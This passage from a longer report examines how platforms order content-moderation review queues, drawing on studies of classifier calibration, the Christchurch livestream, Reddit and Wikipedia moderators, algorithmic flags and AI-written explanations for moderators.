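A classifier can rank its own items correctly and still put a list it shares with another classifier in the wrong order. Suppose a well-calibrated spam classifier scores three posts 0.7, 0.5 and 0.45. A threat classifier, whose scores are half what they should be, scores three other posts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, when their real probabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Sorting all six by score puts the spam classifier's posts first, although the post scored 0.4 has the highest real probability.

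If moderators work from a single list and have time for three reviews, they review the three spam posts and can expect to find 1.65 violations. With correct probabilities, they would review two threats and one spam post and could expect to find 2.1. Testing each classifier separately with a measure such as AUROC would not reveal the error, because doubling or halving all of a classifier's scores doesn't change how it ranks posts.

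Meta's bandit algorithm corrects for this by rescaling each classifier's scores according to what moderators find. But a single correction can hide differences among the posts it covers. Suppose moderators review 1,000 posts that the hate-speech classifier scored 0.8. Half of the 900 English posts are violations, but only 10 of the 100 Swahili posts are. A single correction treats every post with that score as 46% likely to break the rule, which is nearly right for English but more than four times too high for Swahili. Separate corrections for each language would solve the problem if moderators reviewed enough posts in each.

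Even posts in the same language can need different corrections. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier, with people's judgements of posts containing reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. The scores matched those judgements better for some slurs than for others.

Gocmen and colleagues tested HOARC, their rule with capped view forecasts, in simulations with uncalibrated probabilities, and it still outperformed the existing rules. This supports choosing HOARC, but it doesn't show that poor calibration is harmless, because all the rules used the same faulty probabilities.

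### Forecasts that miss a surge

Underestimating B's views lowers its rank just as underestimating its probability does. If the platform expects fewer than 60 views an hour instead of 1,000, B falls to last place even with the correct score of 0.3.

A post's views are hard to forecast because they depend on later events. Gocmen and colleagues mention whether friends like or reshare the post, whether it provokes positive emotion and whether the platform recommends it. Recommendation software can therefore cause errors in the view forecasts that the same company uses for moderation.

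Updating the forecast helps only from the moment of the update. Suppose a post jumps from 20 views an hour to 6,000 and the software recalculates the order once an hour. The post could get 6,000 more views before it moves up, and then it still has to wait for a moderator.

Reach seems to have had little influence on which hateful tweets came down from Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after posting. Those with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear, and violent ones were no more likely to disappear than the rest. But the sample contained only 60 violent hateful tweets, so the researchers could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. The result also doesn't show whether Twitter predicted views badly, gave them little weight or never reviewed most of these tweets.

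### The Christchurch video and the wrong reason for reporting

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). By then the broadcast had ended, and at least one user had reported it.

Rosen (2019) writes in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the live broadcast of the attack on Facebook lasted 17 minutes and got fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, or 29 minutes after it began. The video got about 4,000 views in total before Facebook took it down.

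Facebook gave priority to reports about live video because a quick review might let it alert the emergency services. In 2018 it extended this priority to videos that had ended within the past few hours, but only if they were reported for suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose a different reason, as did several people who reported it later, so the video "was handled according to different procedures", in Rosen's words.

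The rule had a sensible purpose, since a person who has just broadcast a suicide attempt may still be alive. But it made the urgency of a mass shooting depend on which reporting option a viewer picked. Similarly, moderators received reports about the Polish post on transgender people only when users filed them under the suicide rule rather than the hate-speech rule.

Faster review might not have changed much. The livestream had ended by the time the first report arrived, and a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy before Facebook learned of the video. Rosen doesn't say how long the report waited, so outsiders can't calculate how many views the delay added.

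Facebook's classifiers had also missed the video. Rosen explains that the classifiers need thousands of examples to learn from, and that such attacks are rare. He also warns against making them more sensitive, because if they flagged thousands of streams of violent video games, moderators could miss a real attack among them.

The video also shows a weakness in ranking by views. Four thousand views would not put a post near the top of a large platform's list, but in the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload. It removed about 300,000 others, roughly one in five of the copies it caught, after they had appeared. A forecast of views for the original post alone would leave out nearly all of the harm from the copies.

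Facebook said it was "re-examining" its reporting procedures so that more categories would get accelerated review, but Rosen's post names no new category and gives no date. The company also said it would look for ways to get to user reports faster. It rejected a broadcast delay, arguing that with millions of live videos a day, a delay would do little to help and would slow down user reports.

### Whose harm counts for more

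Better data can correct a probability or a view forecast, but it can't determine how much worse one violation is than another. Facebook's attempt to change its weights for hate speech in 2020 shows how contentious that judgment is. The change affected automatic deletion rather than the order of the review queue, but a queue that ranks by severity needs the same kind of weights.

Before a project called "worst of the worst", or WoW, Facebook treated "White people are stupid" the same as a racist or antisemitic slur. The project gave types of attack numerical scores for perceived harm, according to internal documents described in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). In the first phase, engineers classed contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans as "low-sensitivity". These comments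 still broke the rules and users could still report them, but software no longer deleted them automatically. As a result, Facebook deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day.

The evidence for the change came partly from a 2019 survey, which Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg described in the *Washington Post* in 2021. More than 10,000 Facebook users rated 75 examples of hate speech. Almost all of the ten examples they considered worst were aimed at minorities, and white conservatives whom the researchers interviewed in Southern states largely agreed. Yet according to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust aimed at white people and men. It is unclear what period that figure covers.

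The researchers wanted to go further and have software automatically delete only direct threats against anyone and hate speech against people who are Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of more than one race. Executives rejected this in February 2020, objecting that it protected a few groups and left out others, including women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, also predicted resistance from "conservative partners". Facebook's spokesman later said that the full plan would have reduced automatic removals of hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior.

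Supporters of different weights argued that nominally equal treatment had unequal results. Software often removed posts in which Black users described discrimination, because such posts can involve criticism of white people. Danielle Citron, a law professor who reviewed the documents for the newspaper, argued that people can't discuss racism if blunt algorithms filter out the discussion. The researchers also found that the software concentrated on common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" rather than on rarer, more harmful ones.

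The objection about excluded groups is serious, because a weight based on the target's group can give a vicious attack on a Mexican woman, whose group isn't listed, less protection than a milder attack on someone whose group is. A survey can show which posts people find most harmful on average, but not whether a platform should treat the same words differently depending on whom they target. Giving every insult the same severity doesn't avoid the problem, because the order then depends on probability and views, and the most common and easily detected insults can fill the top of the queue.

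### Reports as a way to manipulate the queue

Most of these errors are accidental, but users can also cause them on purpose. If reports raise an item's priority, a group that dislikes a lawful post can push it up the queue by reporting it together. A moderator may then remove it by mistake, and on a platform that hides reported posts until they are reviewed, the post disappears before a moderator has looked at it. The false reports also delay the review of other items. Reviewing a thousand falsely reported posts at a minute each takes moderators nearly 17 hours.

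The obvious defences against coordinated reporting have drawbacks. Merging duplicate reports prevents a crowd from triggering more than one review, but makes a wrong first decision harder to correct. A platform can give less weight to reports from users whose past reports were mostly unfounded, but new users have no record, and users whose valid reports moderators rejected would lose influence too. The Oversight Board's suggestion to count reports relative to a post's reach would help victims whose abusers have small audiences. It would also make small accounts easier to target, because a dozen coordinated reports would be a large number relative to their reach.

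### Scheduling that allows for known errors

A platform that knows how often its classifier is wrong can account for those errors when it orders the queue. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows how to do this for a classifier that sorts items into classes, such as toxic and harmless comments about a particular group.

The usual approach takes the classifier's label at face value and applies the c-mu rule, which favours items that do the most harm per minute of review time. Lee and colleagues instead use the average harm of all the items that get the same label, including those that got it by mistake. For each label *l*, they compute:

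*priority = μₗ × Σₖ P(k | l) × Cₖ′(aₗ)*

Here μₗ is the number of items labelled *l* that a moderator can review per hour, and aₗ is how long the oldest such item has waited. Cₖ′(aₗ) is the rate at which an item truly in class *k* adds harm after that wait. P(k | l) is the share of items labelled *l* that belong to class *k*. The platform can calculate this share from how common each class is and from the classifier's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to items of each true class. A moderator who becomes free gets the oldest item with the highest-priority label.

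Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are toxic. The classifier correctly labels 100 of those 200 as toxic, misses the other 100, and wrongly labels 100 harmless comments as toxic. Waiting harm has a weight of 25 for a toxic comment and 1 for a harmless one, the values the paper uses for comments about LGBTQ people. For simplicity, all reviews take the same time.

| Label | Items | Truly toxic | Weight if the label is trusted | Corrected weight |
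|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 200 | 100 | 25 | 13 |
| Harmless | 800 | 100 | 1 | 4 |

In this example, priority is the weight multiplied by the waiting time. If the platform trusts the labels, a comment labelled harmless has to wait 25 times as long as one labelled toxic before it goes first. With the correction, it has to wait only 3.25 times as long. The correction doesn't identify which comments are mislabelled, but it raises the priority of all comments labelled harmless, relative to those labelled toxic, to allow for the chance that some of them are not harmless.

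Lee and colleagues proved that the corrected rule is close to the best possible when moderators are almost fully occupied. They also tested it in a simulation with real comments on news articles, sorted into ten classes: toxic or harmless comments about each of five groups. The main classifier's accuracy averaged 88% but was only 55% for its worst class. They measured each rule's excess cost over a scheduler given every comment's true class. The corrected rule's excess was about 30% lower than that of the rule that took the labels as correct. The corrected rule also beat the best of 672 configurations of a deep reinforcement-learning system, which learns a schedule by trial and error.

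The same calculation can also help choose a classifier. Lee and colleagues retrained theirs in 500 ways and found that versions with similar accuracy could differ by 15% to 20% in the queueing cost the theory predicted. Some less accurate versions had a lower predicted cost than more accurate ones because their mistakes fell on items where delay mattered less.

These results depend on conditions that large platforms often don't meet. Like the classical rules, the theory assumes that there are enough moderators to keep up and that harm accelerates while an item waits. Lee and colleagues defend the second assumption for the short period when a post might go viral, but acknowledge that harm can't keep accelerating forever. They also treat the moderator's decision as correct.

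The correction depends above all on the platform knowing its classifier's error rates, and on those rates staying stable while it uses them. The paper acknowledges that breaking news or a coordinated flood of toxic posts can change both the error rates and the rate of arrivals. In the three-item example, the correction would help B only if the platform had measured the classifier's errors in B's language separately. Such measurements usually come from items that moderators have already reviewed, and moderators rarely review posts that the classifier scores at 0.01.

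## Do moderators follow the order they are given?

Volunteer moderators can skip items in a review queue, but paid moderators who receive one item at a time mostly can't. In volunteer communities, how much a ranking helps therefore depends on whether moderators work from the top of the list. The most direct evidence is a survey of Reddit moderators in which about half described going through their queue in sequence at least some of the time.

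### What Reddit's moderators say they do

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators. To recruit them, they looked up the subreddits run by people who had posted in five forums about moderation. They kept English-language communities with at least 500 members, two human moderators and an average of ten comments per post, which left 1,646 subreddits. By late April 2025 they had written to the moderators of 1,400 of these. They stopped recruiting early after a controversy broke out over a study that other researchers had run on Reddit without the community's consent.

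The respondents said they moderated 408 subreddits in total, with a median of two each, and had been moderating for five years on average. They are probably more engaged than most moderators, because the search began in forums where people discuss moderation. They also came from only 100 subreddits, about 7% of those contacted.

The survey shows moderators' habits but not how they react to a risk ranking, because Reddit's queue isn't ordered by a model of harm. The newest version of the website lets moderators sort the queue by age or number of reports, but the older version, which 53 of the respondents used, offers little sorting. The mobile app, which 72 used, has only limited filtering.

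Only four of the 110 respondents didn't use the queue. One of them, who moderates two subreddits with millions of members each, leaves most of the work to automated tools and doesn't want "a special page" for the rest. Of the other 106, 56 described working through the queue in sequence as at least part of their method, some from top to bottom and others from bottom to top. A handful said the order doesn't matter as long as they review everything.

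That attitude is reasonable when the queue is short. One respondent usually has fewer than 150 items and clears them in under ten minutes, so even a perfect ranking couldn't get any of them reviewed more than ten minutes sooner. Order matters much more in communities where moderators never finish the queue. The survey can't show whether moderators there also work in sequence, because its questions didn't link respondents' habits to particular subreddits.

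Other respondents pick out one kind of item first, and their preferences often conflict:

| What they review first | Reason they give |
|---|---|
| Newest items | Something happening now needs attention sooner |
| Oldest items | It is fairer, and valid posts don't stay "in limbo" |
| User reports | They are more likely to reflect a real problem |
| Items held by filters | The filter may have caught a legitimate post |
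| Posts | More people see them |
| Comments | They are more likely to contain personal attacks or escalating arguments |

The disagreement arises partly because Reddit's queue mixes visible posts, where a delay can harm readers, with posts hidden by filters, where a delay can harm a legitimate author. Reviewing the newest items first makes sense for visible posts, which tend to get most of their views early. Reviewing the oldest first limits how long any one author has to wait. Ranking both kinds together would require deciding how much weight to give each harm, and Reddit's moderators currently decide that for themselves, with different results.

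Some respondents clear the easy cases first. This agrees with Smith's rule when the items do similar harm, because a quick review delays the others less. But when the difficult items are also the most harmful, they are left waiting while easier ones are reviewed. One respondent tries to avoid this by clearing the obvious cases, then working from oldest to newest while moving severe items ahead.

The respondent whose advice gave the survey its title first handles threads that have drawn several reports, then returns to the isolated reports. The ranking formulas described earlier can miss these clusters because they score each item separately. Five mildly rude comments in one argument could all rank low, even though the argument as a whole needs attention.

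Moderators may not do what they say they do. One respondent advised new moderators to put human reports ahead of automated ones, but described starting with a list that includes both. Another wanted to see human reports first but couldn't get Reddit's interface to do it, and usually sorts by newest. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan analysed the written answers to find the range of practices, not to measure how common each one was. The 56 moderators mentioned working in sequence in answer to an open question, so the true number could be higher. The figure also doesn't show what share would follow a risk ranking, since a moderator who works from bottom to top would review the riskiest items last.

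### Leaving the queue and skipping items

Over 84% of respondents said they at least sometimes leave the queue while reviewing an item to look for more context, most often the surrounding conversation. They also check the author's history, look up earlier decisions or ask a colleague. A moderator of a subreddit about books sometimes has to search the web to check whether a cover is real. Reddit's newer interface can show parts of the conversation and the author's history beside the queue, but even moderators who use it described leaving the queue to find the same information.

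These detours change the order of work. When one respondent finds a rule-breaking comment in the queue, they read the rest of the thread, because other people there are likely to be breaking the same rule. This moderator may then deal with comments that are far down the queue or that nobody has reported. Detours also make review times hard to predict, which matters for any ranking that divides harm by review time. A ten-word comment may take a few seconds to judge, or several minutes if its meaning depends on a long argument.

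Reddit's interface adds work because an item disappears from the queue as soon as a moderator takes any action on it. A moderator who wants to remove a comment, lock the thread and ban the author has to do at least part of this elsewhere, then return to the queue and find their place.

Some moderators skip items they aren't confident about and leave them for someone else, often a more experienced colleague. One said it is "better to wait than to act too fast and regret it". Some also leave a note or message the team, while others mentioned only skipping the item.

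Skipping an item is sensible if someone else then takes it. But if a moderator skips it without telling anyone, the rest of the team can't tell it from an item nobody has opened. Several people may read a difficult item one after another and leave it for someone else, so it can remain undecided even at the top of the list. The survey doesn't measure how many moderators skip items or how long those items then wait. Panel votes like those in Koshy and colleagues' Venire would let a moderator openly hand a hard case to others.

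### What happens when everyone starts at the top

If all the moderators on a team follow the same order, they are likely to open the same items. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan call it a *collision* when two or more moderators work on one item at the same time. In the survey, 74.5% of respondents had experienced a collision, 13.6% had not, and the rest weren't sure. Most described collisions as rare or occasional. Many of the moderators who had frequent collisions were on large teams in large subreddits, where the wasted time matters most. One such moderator found them annoying because the team almost always had a backlog.

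Moderators often find out only afterwards that a colleague was handling the same case, when they try to ban someone who is already banned or when two moderators' comments appear under the same post. Sometimes one moderator removes a post while another is trying to approve it. Reddit's newer interface shows when colleagues are active in the queue, but this feature may not work if part of the team uses the older version. One respondent said the activity signals were too subtle and unreliable to be worth watching.

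Some moderators depart from the order to avoid reviewing the same item as someone else at the same time. They start at the opposite end of the list or in the middle. Some also refresh the page more often to avoid these collisions, and others work in teams spread across time zones so that few people are in the queue at once.

#### A simulation of the shared list

A year earlier, the same two researchers simulated a shared queue in *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024). They identified six possible aims for a moderation team in earlier research: efficiency, a manageable workload, moderators' well-being, accuracy, fairness and agreement. They devised measures for the first three and used them to judge how well the simulated queue worked and which changes might improve it.

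In the simulation, between 2 and 10 moderators work through the same list of 100 items, which each take the same time to review. A moderator who becomes free takes the first undecided item 60% of the time and the second 40%. This rule comes from research on web searches, which found that people pay most attention to the top two results. Two moderators who start together pick the same item 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). When one moderator finishes an item, anyone else working on it stops and chooses another.

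On average, teams took 2.7 times as long as they would have without collisions. Increasing the team from two people to ten should have cut the time to clear the list by 80%, but cut it by only about 35%. In a team of ten, each moderator opened about 60 items and finished only 10.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan then tested three changes. The table compares their results with those for the original list, averaged over the different team sizes.

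| Change | Collisions | Time to clear the list |
|---|---|---|
| Half the team sees the list in reverse | 50% fewer | 36% shorter |
| Each moderator sees a different random order | 61% fewer | 54% shorter |
| A marker always steers moderators away from items under review | None | The shortest possible |

The size of these gains depends heavily on the rule for choosing items. The simulated moderators consider only the top two, so at most two items are in progress at any time, and most of a ten-person team is always duplicating someone else's review. Real moderators also take breaks and work at different hours, and new items keep arriving. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan say their simulation isn't a faithful picture of Reddit and real duplication may be much lower. The later survey supports this caution, since most moderators who had experienced collisions called them rare or occasional.

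The simulation measures efficiency by how soon the team clears the whole list, regardless of which items it reviews first, so it misses a drawback of random orders. If the list were ranked by expected harm, shuffling it would prevent collisions but lose the benefit of the ranking. Showing half the team the list in reverse would make them start with the least harmful items. The marker avoids this problem, because a moderator who sees that a colleague has the first item can take the next one down. Even an imperfect marker helped. Each 20-percentage-point increase in the chance that a moderator would avoid an occupied item shortened the work by about 11%. Software that assigns each item to one person, as Facebook's does, has the same effect as a perfect marker without relying on moderators to notice it.

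#### Who sees the disturbing items

To study well-being, the simulation labels each item as toxic or harmless at random, with equal chances. Collisions, in which moderators open the same item, multiply each moderator's exposure to toxic content. A moderator in a team of ten who opens 60 items sees about 30 toxic ones, compared with about 5 if the team shared the work without duplication.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan also measured the longest unbroken run of toxic items that each moderator saw. With the original list, it averaged 5.3. The best results were about 3 with random orders and 2.5 with the perfect marker, but in teams of two to four the longest run stayed between 4 and 5 whatever the change. Chance can explain most of this pattern. The longest run of heads averages about five in 50 tosses of a fair coin and just under three in ten tosses. These changes therefore probably shortened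 the runs mainly by reducing the number of items each moderator opened.

The researchers next tried to break up the runs by alternating toxic and harmless items. This helped with random orders and some other arrangements, but with the perfect marker, the longest runs became longer than on the original list.

A list that alternates toxic and non-toxic items may not alternate for each moderator when several share it. If two moderators work down the list at the same speed and each skips the item the other has taken, one reviews items 1, 3 and 5 and the other reviews 2, 4 and 6. One of them gets every toxic item and the other gets none. Software meant to limit exposure therefore has to track what each moderator has already seen.

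### Wikipedia conversations ranked by risk

In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) showed Wikipedia moderators a list ranked by risk, unlike the one Reddit's moderators described. Their tool ranks live conversations on *talk pages*, where editors discuss the content of articles, by how likely each conversation is to turn hostile. They then interviewed nine administrators, volunteers whom the community has elected and given powers such as blocking users. Wikipedia's moderators were already familiar with ranked lists through Huggle, a popular tool that orders edits by how likely they are to be vandalism.

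Unlike an ordinary review queue, the tool ranks conversations that may not yet contain anything to remove. A model called CRAFT uses the comments so far to estimate the probability that the next one will be antisocial, and updates the estimate after every new comment. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of actual cases it catches, is about 70%. According to Schluger and colleagues, this is close to the scores of some models that Wikipedia already used to detect bad edits, but people are still more accurate at this kind of forecast.

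The main screen lists each conversation with its rank, title and score, with darker red for higher risk. An arrow shows how much the score has just risen or fallen. Clicking on a title opens the full conversation, with the score at the time of each comment. The tool followed eight talk pages that the researchers expected to be contentious, including those on Donald Trump, global warming and the COVID-19 pandemic. In one example list, a discussion of how to romanise Korean names ranked first, with a score of 0.78.

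Each interview lasted about an hour, and the administrator spent the second half trying the tool on live conversations. Some administrators had trouble finding at-risk conversations without it. One said that about 60 ongoing conversations were at risk at any time, too many to monitor, and usually found trouble by chance or waited until somebody asked for help. Another often left a tense discussion if the topic wasn't interesting, and so missed the moment when it escalated. Volunteers choose their work partly by interest, so they may not follow a ranked order.

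Five of the nine administrators said that the score and the arrow would help them find conversations to watch. One would pick the conversations with the highest scores, while another would look at those with rising scores and ignore any that had been quiet for more than two or three days. If one conversation had stayed at 0.6 all day and another had just climbed from 0.2 to 0.45, the first administrator would open the one at 0.6 and the second would open the one at 0.45. Extra information can make a ranking more useful, but it can also give people reasons to depart from it.

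The administrators also wanted more information. Three asked for the age of each conversation, although the tool already left out inactive conversations without telling them. Three wanted a summary of where the conversation had ended up, since arguments often drift from the title. Five wanted details about the participants, such as their usernames, experience or past activity. Schluger and colleagues were wary of that last request because scoring people on their history could reinforce a model's bias against certain groups.

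The researchers also asked the administrators to judge several conversations before seeing the scores. The scores mostly matched the administrators' impressions. One administrator thought a high score was wrong because the angry participant would probably leave Wikipedia instead of replying. The model's forecast of a hostile reply would then be wrong, but Wikipedia would still have lost an editor, which the model isn't designed to predict.

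One administrator would trust the tool to point out a heated discussion but not to recommend blocking anyone. Wikipedia's rules don't allow formal sanctions before an offence in any case. An administrator who sees trouble coming can join the discussion, try to calm it or remind people of the rules. Some said this often works, but another had found it ineffective because people assume that an administrator who turns up early is preparing to punish them. Several also wanted to know which comment or person would cause a conversation to go wrong. Schluger and colleagues advise against using the tool for this, because the model learns which patterns tend to come before hostility, and a pattern doesn't show who provoked whom.

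The interviews show that experienced moderators can see a use for a risk ranking, but not that they would follow one. The nine administrators recruited one another by recommendation, and they tried the tool for less than an hour with a researcher present. Nobody tested which conversations they would open in a normal week, or whether they would still be using the list a month later.

### Paid moderators and severe material

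These studies used volunteers or simulated agents, so they don't show how often paid moderators skip items when the software lets them, or whether quotas make them rush the difficult ones. They also don't measure whether ranking by severity gives the same people more disturbing material. The main result of Meta's live test of its bandit, a 13% gain in integrity value, can't settle that last question because the gain could have come from more severe posts, from posts with larger audiences or from both.

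To see how a ranking might affect moderators' exposure to disturbing content, suppose 1,000 items are waiting in the morning, 100 of them are disturbing, and ten moderators can each review 50 items during the day.

| Arrangement | Disturbing items reviewed | Exposure of each moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 50 | About 5, spread through the day |
| Most severe first, divided equally | 100 | 10, all at the start of the day |
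| Two specialists take all the disturbing items | 100 | 50 for each specialist, none for the other eight |

Ranking by severity doubles the team's total exposure here because the moderators have time for only half the items. If they could review all 1,000, they would see 100 disturbing items whatever the order, and the ranking would affect only when they saw them. Specialisation concentrates the disturbing items on a few people, and in the third arrangement each specialist spends the entire day on them.

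Real queues will differ from this example because an item's severity doesn't always match how upsetting it is to view. A credible written threat may be among the most urgent items yet be easier to look at than a gory video ranked far below it. Meta's moderators specialise by policy area, which brings them closer to the third arrangement, but the company's plan to have AI systems take over repetitive reviews of graphic content would reduce exposure under all three.

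A company could also space out the disturbing items, though moderators would reach some of them later. If each moderator in the second arrangement reviewed an ordinary item after every disturbing one, the tenth disturbing item would come up nineteenth instead of tenth. At a minute per review, it would stay online nine minutes longer. Software that hands out items one at a time can space them separately for each moderator, because it records what that person has just reviewed. The simulation can't show whether the breaks would give moderators any relief, because it only counts toxic items and doesn't model how people react to them.

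## Do scores and flags sway moderators' decisions?

A flag or displayed score can lead a moderator to open an item they would otherwise have passed over, and it can change their decision once they have read the item. Only the second effect can be *over-reliance*, which means accepting a score or flag where the moderator's own judgement would have been better. The opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, is dismissing a score or flag that would have improved the decision.

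Volunteer moderators choose what to open, so a flag can affect which items they look at as well as how they judge them. If a paid moderator has to open every item, seeing a score can affect only how closely they look and what they conclude.

Over-reliance is easy to miss because it can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose software flags 100 posts, 80 of them correctly. A moderator who can't see the flags recognises 64 of the 80 violations and 15 of the 20 harmless posts, so 79 decisions are right. A moderator who agrees with every flag gets 80 right, but removes all 20 harmless posts instead of 5. Human review is meant to correct the software's mistakes, and this moderator corrects none of them.

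### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

The best evidence from real moderation comes from Wikipedia. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Editors there could switch on RCFilters, which marks edits in the list of recent changes yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". The predictions come from ORES, a classifier that Halfaker helped to develop.

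The list also shows whether the person has an account and a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile). Patrollers treat the lack of either as a warning sign, because newcomers and people without accounts break the rules more often. As a result, patrollers unduly suspect some good edits and miss some bad ones by people who look trustworthy. The researchers wanted to know whether flags would reduce this bias.

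They used a method called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose a school gives extra lessons to every pupil who scores below 50 in a test. Pupils who score 49 and 50 are nearly alike, so if those who scored 49 do much better the following year, the lessons are the likely reason. In the same way, an edit that scores just above a threshold gets a flag, and a nearly identical edit just below it doesn't. The thresholds were arbitrary and varied between languages and over time, and editors had little control over their edits' scores.

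The researchers drew a weighted sample from the nearly 17 million edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates of the chance of a revert just below and just above each threshold on English Wikipedia. Each column comes from a separate model, so the figures for all editors are not exact averages of the other two.

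| Threshold | All editors | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | 6% → 17% | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% |
| Likely damaging (orange) | 25% → 47% | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% |
| Very likely damaging (red) | 73% → 80% | Odds up 43% to 62% | Odds up 11% to 49% |

Even the mildest warning tripled the chance of a revert. At the yellow and orange thresholds, flags had a larger effect on edits by registered editors, which patrollers otherwise tended to leave alone. Just below the orange threshold, patrollers were more than twice as likely to revert an unregistered editor's edit as a registered editor's, a gap of 18 percentage points. Just above it, the gap was less than 6 points.

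The red threshold is harder to interpret. Edits just below it already qualify for an orange flag, so the comparison is between orange and red flags. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also know of bots that automatically revert edits at this threshold on some of the wikis, and these bots may have caused part of the jump.

Judging by which editors had a user page, much of the new scrutiny seems to have fallen on newcomers with accounts, and less on long-standing members. The abstract, however, describes the editors whose reverts rose most as "established". Among registered editors at the yellow threshold, a flag raised the chance of a revert from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a user page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. The researchers detected no such difference at the other two thresholds. Near the orange threshold, more than 90% of the edits by registered editors came from people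 without a user page.

The researchers suggest that people without user pages may not have attracted much unfair suspicion in the first place, or that flags replace some warning signs and reinforce others. ORES is biased against both people without user pages and unregistered editors, and more strongly against unregistered editors. That makes the narrower gap between registered and unregistered editors more surprising, since one might expect a biased classifier to widen it.

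### Did the flags draw attention or change minds?

The chance that an edit is reverted is the chance that somebody opens it multiplied by the chance that they then revert it. Wikipedia's history records reverts, but the study had no record of which edits patrollers opened. Two different explanations therefore fit the same result, as these invented figures show.

| What the flag changes | Edits opened | Opened edits reverted | All edits reverted |
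|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 10% → 30% | 60% → 60% | 6% → 18% |
| Judgement only | 30% → 30% | 20% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

Much of the effect probably comes from flags drawing patrollers' attention to edits. RCFilters can hide unflagged edits, and patrollers who use it that way never see edits just below the threshold. The yellow flag also had the largest effect on the odds of a revert, although RCFilters doesn't show it by default. The patrollers who turn it on are probably those most intent on finding damage. But the study can't rule out that patrollers also judge a doubtful edit more harshly because it is marked in orange.

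How often other editors undid the reverts gives some evidence about patrollers' judgement. If patrollers were reverting good edits because of the colour, other editors should have undone more of those reverts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore measured the share of reverts that a third editor undid. For edits by unregistered editors, the share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. They found no clear change at the yellow threshold, and none at any threshold for edits by registered editors without a user page.

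These drops are small, about three or four fewer undone per thousand reverts, but they are more informative when combined with the rise in reverts. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the orange threshold, patrollers would revert 335, and third editors would undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above the threshold, patrollers would revert 502, and third editors would undo about 14. So the flag comes with 167 more reverts, of which only about 4 (roughly 2%) are undone. The reverts that patrollers made only because of a flag seem to have been slightly better than the rest, although one would expect them to be worse.

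This is evidence against simple over-reliance, in which patrollers revert whatever the software marks. It isn't conclusive, because the third editor may have seen the same flag and trusted it too. A revert can also stand because nobody cared enough to undo it. Many yellow-flagged edits come from well-meaning newcomers, and few editors defend a clumsy but honest addition. The share of reverts that third editors undid fell, but the number rose, so more people had a good edit removed, at least for a while.

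### Wrong explanations on difficult posts

An experiment can separate judgement from attention by having everyone review the same items. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators and judge 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The researchers picked the 20 difficult posts from those a classifier had got wrong.

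Each participant worked under one of four conditions. Some saw only the posts. Others also saw the name of the group that a post targeted, as identified by a language model. The rest saw each post with a sentence, written by either GPT-3.5 or the researchers, explaining the stereotype that the post implied or why it was harmless. GPT-3.5's explanations were right for all the easy posts and nine of the ten harmless but suspicious ones, but for only six of the ten subtly toxic ones.

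The researchers' explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points compared with no explanation, while GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4. Two posts show what lies behind the smaller gain:

- One post relied on a stereotype about transgender people, and about 60% of participants without an explanation failed to flag it. The model recognised the stereotype, and the share of correct answers rose by 20.5 points.
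- The model described another subtly toxic post as harmless. Only 39.8% of the people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

The second post shows over-reliance directly, because many of the people who followed the model would have done better on their own. But it is a single post that the researchers chose as an illustration, and they didn't deliberately vary whether an explanation was right.

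Participants also didn't seem to notice how much worse the model's explanations were. About 77% of those who read the model's explanations agreed that they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of those who read the researchers' versions. Moderators could therefore tell a platform that an AI's explanations are helpful even when some of them are misleading.

All three kinds of help raised the median time per post from about 11 seconds to about 15. Showing participants only the name of the targeted group added nearly as much time as a full explanation but didn't make them more accurate, and more of them found the task mentally demanding. Reading one or two words doesn't take four seconds, so participants were probably trying to work out what the hint meant.

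### What happened with professional moderators

Crowdworkers who have just learned the rules may depend on help more than people who apply them every day. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts from a public collection, 800 in each of three settings:

- The post alone.
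- The post with a general statement of the rule that it supposedly broke.
- The post with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for instance as the target and as a dehumanising comparison.

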